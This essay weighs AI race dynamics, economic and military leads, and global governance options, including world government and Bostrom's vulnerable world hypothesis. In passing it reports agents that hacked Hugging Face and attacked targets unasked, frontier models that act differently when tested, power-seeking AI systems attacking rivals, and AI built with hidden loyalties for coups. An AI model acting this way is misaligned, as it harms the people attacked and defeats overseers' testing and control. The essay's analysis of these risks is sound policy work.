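AI can widen a lead by speeding up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. A given lag matters more when progress is faster. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If AI made research ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in those seven months as it used to make in almost six years. China might still reach the same point seven months later, but a lot could happen in between.

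Compute could have a similar effect. A country with more chips can run more automated researchers, which can help design better chips. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI, and that their large lead in compute puts them in a strong position to do so. But chips need electricity. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States' entire capacity.

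Faster growth could turn a lead in AI into a lead in nearly everything. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AI lets one grow at 30% a year while the other grows at 5%. After ten years, the first economy would be about 8.5 times as large as the second. Aschenbrenner thought growth of tens of percent a year was plausible. But RAND, an American research organisation, used a model to estimate that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If one country grew at 5.8% and the other at 2%, the first economy would be only 44% larger than the second after ten years.

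Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a lead could widen even if every country had the same AI. With AGI and robots, a country could spend its output on making more labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. If *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant, its output after *t* years is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

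With *k* at 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. Forethought presents the idea tentatively and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

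Trade also weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States above half, much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 8/(8 + 3), or 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

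A country that stopped trading would lose foreign supplies it needs, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that every country's output might at first fall to a third of its previous level. A government might accept that loss if it expected its economy to double every year afterwards, or it might reduce its dependence gradually.

### How others catch up

The best reason to doubt that one country would pull away is that the others can copy it. Rivals can buy the leader's new technologies, steal them or work out how they were made instead of having to discover them. They can also simply download any model that its developers release openly. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a chart of its performance. In the earlier example, if copying let the slower country grow at 20% a year instead of 5%, the leader would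 be 2.2 times its size after ten years instead of 8.5 times.

American companies would probably help spread the technology. AI can supply ideas, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that tell workers in German factories how to build better robots. Several American companies would compete for the work, so the German firms might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer.

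Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Secrets may become easier to keep once AI systems do all the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that no human employee would then know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could join the team. That would remove some of the usual ways secrets get out, but a thief who stole the model's files would have the whole team of AI researchers.

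A country can also be free to copy a technology but unable to use it. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although Mali has had two centuries to adopt Britain's inventions. China is much better placed to copy, because it has engineers, factories and its own chip industry. AI could therefore leave most countries far behind without making any one country dominant.

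### Whether a lead would win a war

A country might also turn its lead into military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

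Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Simple arithmetic gives some support to James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 400 warheads, four survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 2%. But this assumes that each warhead's fate is independent, which would not be true of a cyberattack that disabled the whole arsenal at once.

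The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had few bombs and did not want another war. A government with superintelligence would have much more than one new weapon, but it would still have to be willing to use its power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better AI model turns into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. This matters for anyone who wants to win the race, because an AI powerful enough to secure domination may also be harder to control.

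### When the rivals are AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single superintelligence or several will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. They are writing about AI systems that seek power for themselves, not about states. In their simplest model, the first such system attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can, and the second tries to get a defence ready in time. If the second starts *L* days later, an attack takes *A* days to prepare and a defence takes *D* days, the first system ends up alone when

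*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose one AI system needs ten days to carry out an attack and a second needs five to build a defence. If the second system starts 60 days after the first, its defence is ready on day 65, long after the attack is complete. If it starts two days after, its defence is ready on day 7 and it survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects the second system to lag by months and attacks to take days should put the chance of a single winner at 90% or more.

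The model does not transfer well to states, because a nuclear power already has its defence in place. States would also take longer to prepare an attack, and they can bargain, which the model rules out.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, people have a 90% chance of having no ally, but if there are many, about a tenth of them would be on people's side. This argument works only if the chances are independent. Developers who all used the same flawed training method might produce a thousand systems with the same bad values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a war between AI systems. The argument doesn't show that a world with several powerful states is safer, since a single country could run many different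 systems.

### Winning first and governing afterwards

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win mainly because he fears a close race and a Chinese victory. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush from human-level AI to superintelligence without stopping to check that its systems were safe. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safer. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also links a longer lead to greater caution.

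Aschenbrenner doesn't believe in an early treaty. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a state that secretly built a few more gained little, whereas a secret AI project might give a state a decisive advantage. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win and offer China a deal. The United States would stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He compares this to the way American power upheld the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

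Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fit the history very well. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and had thousands of warheads of its own, so the United States did not impose it after winning a race. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, and the Soviet Union refused it. Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead was too small then, but a war or an accident may already have happened by the time a lead is so large that nobody doubts it.

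Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy for a group of countries in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, secure the chip supply chain and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use the technology to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its strongest opponents would become isolated and eventually have good reason to stop competing.

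A coalition that dominated everyone else might not stay together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared belief in democracy could hold such a group together. This is plausible, though democracies have had bitter disputes over trade.

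### How Amodei's position changed

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, though carefully, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he wanted the leaders themselves to slow down, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

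He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He still wanted to keep a lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he continued to support restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The main change was the timing. In 2024 he hoped to make adversaries an offer after democracies had pulled ahead, but in 2026 he wanted restraint and talks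 during the race.

How far this restraint can go depends on the size of the lead. Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If each wait set American companies back three months and China kept going, two to four waits would erase a lead of six to 12 months. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than this, because other research could continue during a wait and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

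American laboratories are even closer to each other, seldom more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone would probably fall behind another American company before it fell behind China. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, while Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A national lead gives American companies time for safety only if something stops them from using that time to compete with each other, which is why Amodei asked Congress for a law.

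Neither government welcomed the September essay. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. It is hard to seek a government's cooperation while saying publicly that its success would be a disaster.

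### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues object that a country which races to win could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, as people who want to race usually believe, then rivals have good reason to attack the leader and everyone has good reason to cut corners on safety.

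The United States might lose an AI race through theft. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that American laboratories were so insecure that China could easily steal their methods, and perhaps a finished model. Without much better security, American research could end up helping China, which could then overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

China might also attack while it still could. In 1914 many German generals thought war was better sooner than later, because Russia would finish rearming by about 1917. Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 units of something they both want. A war now would leave China with 30, but if it waits until the United States dominates, it will get only 5. The United States could promise China 35 to avoid a war, and both would be better off. But once the United States dominated, nothing would make it keep the promise, so China might prefer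 to fight. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has this weakness. He admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI research, but they think a race could still lead to war indirectly. It could worsen a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A weaker state that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons.

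Even if each step of a plan to win the AI race is likely to succeed, the whole plan may not be. If the United States has a 90% chance of avoiding war, a 70% chance of then winning the race and an 80% chance of keeping control of its hastily built system, the chance that all three go well is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. The winner would still have to use its power well. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about alignment.

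These invented numbers don't prove that racing is a mistake, because talks can fail too. If the United States stopped alone and China went on to build an uncontrolled superintelligence, American restraint would have achieved nothing. Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the view that China is not yet racing, and China could start. Amodei's plan to negotiate while keeping a lead guards against that possibility, but the plan's chip controls may convince China that the talks are meant to keep it behind.

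The arguments for racing and the fear of war both depend on the possibility that a lead in AI could be decisive. If Fearon is right that nobody can disarm a nuclear power, the United States has less need to win and China has less reason to attack. The danger of losing control would remain, because a runaway system could do terrible harm without giving its maker power over other countries. So if there is real doubt that a lead could ever be decisive, the case for slowing down is stronger than the case for racing.

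Some safety measures help whoever is ahead. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing ways to keep AI under control for the same reason: no country gains when its rival loses control. Governments would have to choose carefully which methods to share, because some could also make a rival's AI more capable.

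### AI as an aid to agreement

Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could also make cooperation easier by monitoring agreements, reducing misjudgements and helping countries make binding promises. Monitoring is the simplest of these. If forbidden training left ten suspicious entries among a million in a data centre's records, inspectors who could read only 2% of the records would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. An AI system that read half the records would have a 99.9% chance, if it could recognise the entries. It could also act as a neutral monitor that reports only whether a site has complied.

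AI might also prevent the winner from breaking its promise. The United States and China could jointly build a system that controls the power supply of their largest data centres. Experts from both sides would examine its code and training and install it in both countries. If either country exceeded the agreed limits, the system would switch off that country's chips without a politician's order, so China would not have to rely on American goodwill alone.

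Both governments would have to trust the system completely, and researchers cannot yet give them good grounds for that. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. One side might hide a flaw in the system that only it knew how to exploit. A government could also send soldiers to reconnect the power, though that would at least reveal the violation. The most serious difficulty is timing. The countries would need a trustworthy system before either gained a decisive lead, but AI good enough for the job might not arrive until about the same time as that lead.

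More credible promises would not always favour peace or equality. A country could use the same technology to make an irrevocable threat, much like the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to launch a nuclear strike after an attack had killed Soviet leaders. Forethought notes that members of a dominant trading bloc could use AI to guarantee that they would never split up, making it harder for outsiders to challenge them. Monitoring carries less of this risk and requires less trust, because people can check a suspicious record for themselves before acting on it.

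## How each order can fail

An order that makes coordination easy can still fail, because an authority that can impose a sound safety rule can also impose a mistaken or oppressive one. In 1948 the Soviet government made the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, the official doctrine of Soviet biology, and biologists who disagreed lost their jobs. Geneticists abroad kept working, so Soviet biologists could use foreign research to catch up after Lysenko's fall in the 1960s. If a world authority on AI made a similar mistake, there would be no foreign scientists to prove it wrong.

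### Tyranny with no outside world

Dante argued in the 14th century that a ruler of the whole world would keep the peace because he would have nothing left to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought instead that laws lose their force as a government's reach grows, and that a universal despotism would end "in the graveyard of freedom". But Kant was describing one power that had overpowered and absorbed the rest, and his ideal was still a world republic. His warning therefore fits a conquering hegemon better than a federation that states joined freely.

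People can escape a bad national government by leaving the country. Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, calls this voting with one's feet and points out that nobody could escape a bad world government this way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds in a summary of his case that voters already know too little about national politics and would know even less about a world government.

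The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a lack of outsiders could also make tyranny last. He argued on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks these regimes are most vulnerable at succession, because a founder's heirs can see that freer countries are richer and happier, and they lose faith in the system. Under a world government, the heirs would have no freer countries to compare the system with.

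The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Refuges clearly mattered in East Germany, which built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop its people from leaving and collapsed soon after Hungary opened an escape route in 1989. The effect of outside examples is less clear. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more content with their government than those who could not. North Korea's ruling family has also passed power from father to son twice, despite having a far richer country next door.

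On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, while admitting that this involved guesswork. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, suggested that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two under a world government is probably far below 50%, but that even a small risk of something so terrible should worry people. People who want a world authority to prevent a small risk of extinction reason in the same way, so the argument supports neither side without a comparison of the two risks.

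### Seizing power with AI and keeping it

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But automated soldiers and officials might obey any order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

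A company's chief executive could be among those few, and Forethought warns that he might outwit, collude with or ignore the board. A government project has the same weakness if its AI obeys one official. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders search it for hidden loyalties, though researchers cannot yet be sure of finding them.

AI could also solve the succession problem that brought down earlier tyrannies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions for a very long time. A state of affairs that becomes this hard to change is called lock-in. A ruler could leave a detailed record of his aims with AI systems that enforce them after his death. Copies of these systems in many places could check each other for errors, so the aims would not drift as they do when people pass them on.

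Even a well-meaning federation could lock in its founders' views by building them into AI systems that nobody could later overrule. If people in 1800 had been able to do this, many countries' laws might still permit slavery. Such lock-in would require AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people give them, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

### One mistake copied everywhere

A mistake in a safety rule that every AI developer must follow could spread as widely as the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers in July 2024. That update crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world.

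Suppose five countries each choose their own safety test, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they all used the same test instead, either all five would miss the flaw or none would.

| | Five separate tests | One common test |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries that miss the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one misses it | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five miss it | 0.001% | 10% |

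Separate tests are better if the flaw harms only the country that misses it. The average damage is the same as with a common test, but at least one country almost always finds the flaw and can warn the others. If a single failure can harm the whole world, the common test is better because it reduces the chance of a failure from 41% to 10%.

A mistake may also last longer under a single authority. Bostrom warns in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a world government could be a "single point of failure". If an ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

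### Divided powers, exits and time limits

A constitution can reduce these dangers by requiring several governments to agree. Suppose five governments hold keys to a system that can shut down any large data centre in the world. Each has an independent 10% chance of coming under a leader who would abuse the system, and a 20% chance of wrongly refusing to use it in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough governments would abuse it | Chance that they fail to act in an emergency |
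|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three | 0.9% | 6% |
| Five | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring all five keys almost rules out abuse but usually leaves the system useless in an emergency. Three keys are a reasonable compromise here, as long as the governments are independent. If a hegemon could bully two others into turning their keys, the protection against abuse would disappear.

A right of exit answers part of Somin's objection. If a federation controlled only dangerous AI, its members could keep different laws on nearly everything else, and people could still move between them, though they could not escape the AI law. But a country that could leave the federation with all its chips could start a race. A federation could make members give up their largest data centres first, as the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would, but this would be hardest to enforce against the most powerful members.

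Time limits are an old safeguard. In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office as expected. Then Sulla took it without a time limit, and Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Both had armies that would follow them against the state. An interim agreement on AI, like the one Forethought recommends, would be just as fragile if its leaders controlled an army of machines when they were due to step down.

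Daniel Deudney proposes that states bind each other, an arrangement he calls "negarchy", as an alternative to both anarchy and hierarchy. He fears that people are unsafe under anarchy because others can attack them, and under hierarchy because their rulers can. When a colleague warned about government, Hughes (2008) likewise replied, in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, that "there are also risks of anarchy".

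### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Thomas Hobbes thought anarchy among states was tolerable because each state could still protect its own people's work. Bostrom asks what happens if a technology makes that protection impossible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back, because people can't un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

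If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, people would sooner or later have destroyed many cities. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the world's glass.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

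- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No one can reliably solve the gravest disputes and coordination problems between states.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of danger from technology. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a few malicious people could cause a catastrophe. Other technologies would tempt powerful states to cause one, for instance by making it safe to strike first in a nuclear war. He puts a reckless race to superintelligence in this second group. In the third kind, millions of people each do a little harm, as in a much worse version of global warming. A technology could also have a hidden danger that even careful, cooperative people would miss. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test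 to release about six megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The Cold War shows how states can fail to deal with a danger they all recognise. They built up 70,000 nuclear warheads, and President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. Bostrom notes that other experts, including Kenneth Waltz, thought the risk was always very low. The danger of such a war remains, and Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order over removing the threat.

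### Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

Very few people want to destroy the world, but with a dangerous enough technology, a few could be enough to do it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them had the means to start a deadly pandemic and tried, police who stopped 99% would still miss 80. To keep the chance of any attempt succeeding below 10%, police would have to stop about 99.999%.

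Making people less violent would not help much either. Suppose it could take anywhere from one to 10,000 violent people to devastate civilisation, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Halving the number of violent people from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent disaster only if the number needed is between those two figures, which has about a 7.5% chance. Bostrom's estimate is 5% to 10%.

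Bostrom concludes that the only general protection against such a technology would be "extremely effective preventive policing". He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. A dangerous discovery might leave only days to react, so governments would need to build the system in advance, even if they kept it mostly switched off. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that building a carefully limited system in calm times might be safer than building a harsher one in a panic.

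Surveillance would not stop states from racing each other, and Bostrom says that stronger control at home could make conflict between them worse. Solving that problem requires global governance that can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. By his argument, either a strong international institution or one dominant superpower could provide it. He mostly leaves the dangers aside and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them.

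As long as only a few huge data centres can train the most dangerous AI systems, the vulnerable world hypothesis supports inspecting those data centres and restraining the governments behind them, but not putting cameras in people's homes. If anyone could build such a system on ordinary computers, the case for watching everyone would be much harder to dismiss.

### Objections to Bostrom

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that repression can create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. Surveillance could drive more people to extremes, which would then seem to justify more surveillance.

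Surveillance could make more people dangerous, but this would defeat the policy's purpose only if the effect were large. Suppose there are 8,000 dangerous people and ordinary policing stops 90% of them, leaving 800. If surveillance triples their number to 24,000 but stops 99%, only 240 are left. If it stops 95%, 1,200 are left, more than before. Nobody knows the real figures, and a novel is weak evidence, but the objection shows that policing can stop a larger share of dangerous people and still leave the public less safe.

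Ćirković would also map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones instead of discovering them by chance. He compares this to a mechanic who can find a fault without knowing every part of a car. For AI, that might mean forecasting what a larger model could do before training it. A good map would help, but rivals might rush to build any powerful weapon it showed. Ćirković accepts that in a sufficiently unlucky world, something like Bostrom's surveillance might still be necessary.

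Others ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that governments should treat threats to human survival as threats to humankind's security, because treating them as national security issues could make them worse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that this could give a powerful group an excuse to pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also worry that governments could justify almost any emergency measure if they had to guard against every possible risk instead of specific threats. Their objection is a good reason to let the people under a safety regime help define its limits, though it does not show that the risks are unreal.

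### The failures of a hegemon

Great powers often exempt themselves from rules they support for others. The United States helped create international courts for war crimes in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, but in 2002 Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the new International Criminal Court. A hegemon might similarly limit how other countries train AI while exempting its own military projects, which would give other governments less reason to obey.

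A hegemon's policy can also change with its government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Countries that rely on an American AI safety regime would have to prepare for such reversals, perhaps by building their own frontier models. But elections can also end a bad policy, and a world dictator would not have to hold them.

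A unipolar order can also fail when the leading state declines. After the Second World War, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. By 1971 it no longer had enough gold to cover the dollars abroad, and President Nixon suspended the exchange without consulting his allies. The world economy adjusted, partly because other governments and institutions could help. An AI safety regime that depended on American chips could break down in the same way once other countries made chips as good. If dangerous training resumed during the breakdown, there might be no time to adjust.

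A declining hegemon may also fight to keep its position, or be tempted to start a preventive war. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and most predate nuclear weapons. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, though the two had much more in common than the United States and China do.

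### Which failures people could undo

The failures differ in how quickly they happen and who would be left to correct them.

| Failure | How quickly it could happen | Whether people could undo it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reckless race ends in human extinction | Perhaps days or years after control is lost | No | Nobody |
| A war between great powers | Hours, if nuclear | Partly, over decades | Survivors and countries outside the war |
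| A hegemon abandons its safety rules | A day | Usually, if no disaster happens first | Its voters and courts, or other countries |
| A federation adopts a bad safety test | Unnoticed until something goes wrong | Yes, if the damage is limited | Independent testers, courts and member states |
| A world government becomes a tyranny | Years, or less with AI | Possibly never | Rebels and disloyal officials, unless AI has replaced them |

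Extinction is possible under any of the three orders, because a federation or hegemon could also lose control of its AI. One change in a hegemon's policy could start a race that nobody could stop, even though a hegemon's failures look the easiest to reverse. A world tyranny might eventually fall, but lock-in could make it almost as permanent as extinction.

A government that can act quickly can also make mistakes quickly. A federation that needed months of votes and court hearings would be less likely to issue a poorly explained order like the American one of June 2026, but it would also be too slow to stop an AI system that was escaping.

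### How the ranking depends on values

People who agree about all these risks can still prefer different orders. Suppose each disaster has the following chance of happening over the next century (the figures are invented).

| | Multipolar order | Hegemon | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Lasting world tyranny | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Great-power war that people survive | 20% | 15% | 5% |

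Extinction counts here as a loss of 100 units. An order's expected loss is the sum of each outcome's chance multiplied by its loss, and a lower figure is better. If tyranny counts as 20 units and war as 10, the multipolar order's expected loss is 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.20 × 10, or 12.2.

| Loss from tyranny | Loss from war | Multipolar order | Hegemon | Federation | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
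| 20 | 10 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 | Federation |
| 100 | 10 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | Hegemon |
| 200 | 10 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | Multipolar |
| 100 | 60 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | Federation |

The first row suits someone who thinks people could eventually overthrow a tyranny but could not recover from extinction. The third suits someone who thinks endless oppression would be worse than extinction. In the second and fourth rows, tyranny is as bad as extinction, and the best order depends on how much weight one gives to war.

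The ranking depends as much on the probabilities as on the values. If divided powers reduced the federation's risk of tyranny from 12% to 6%, its expected loss in the second row would fall from 15.5 to 9.5, making it the best order there too. If incompetent inspectors instead raised its risk of extinction from 3% to 10%, its expected loss would be 22.5, the worst in that row.
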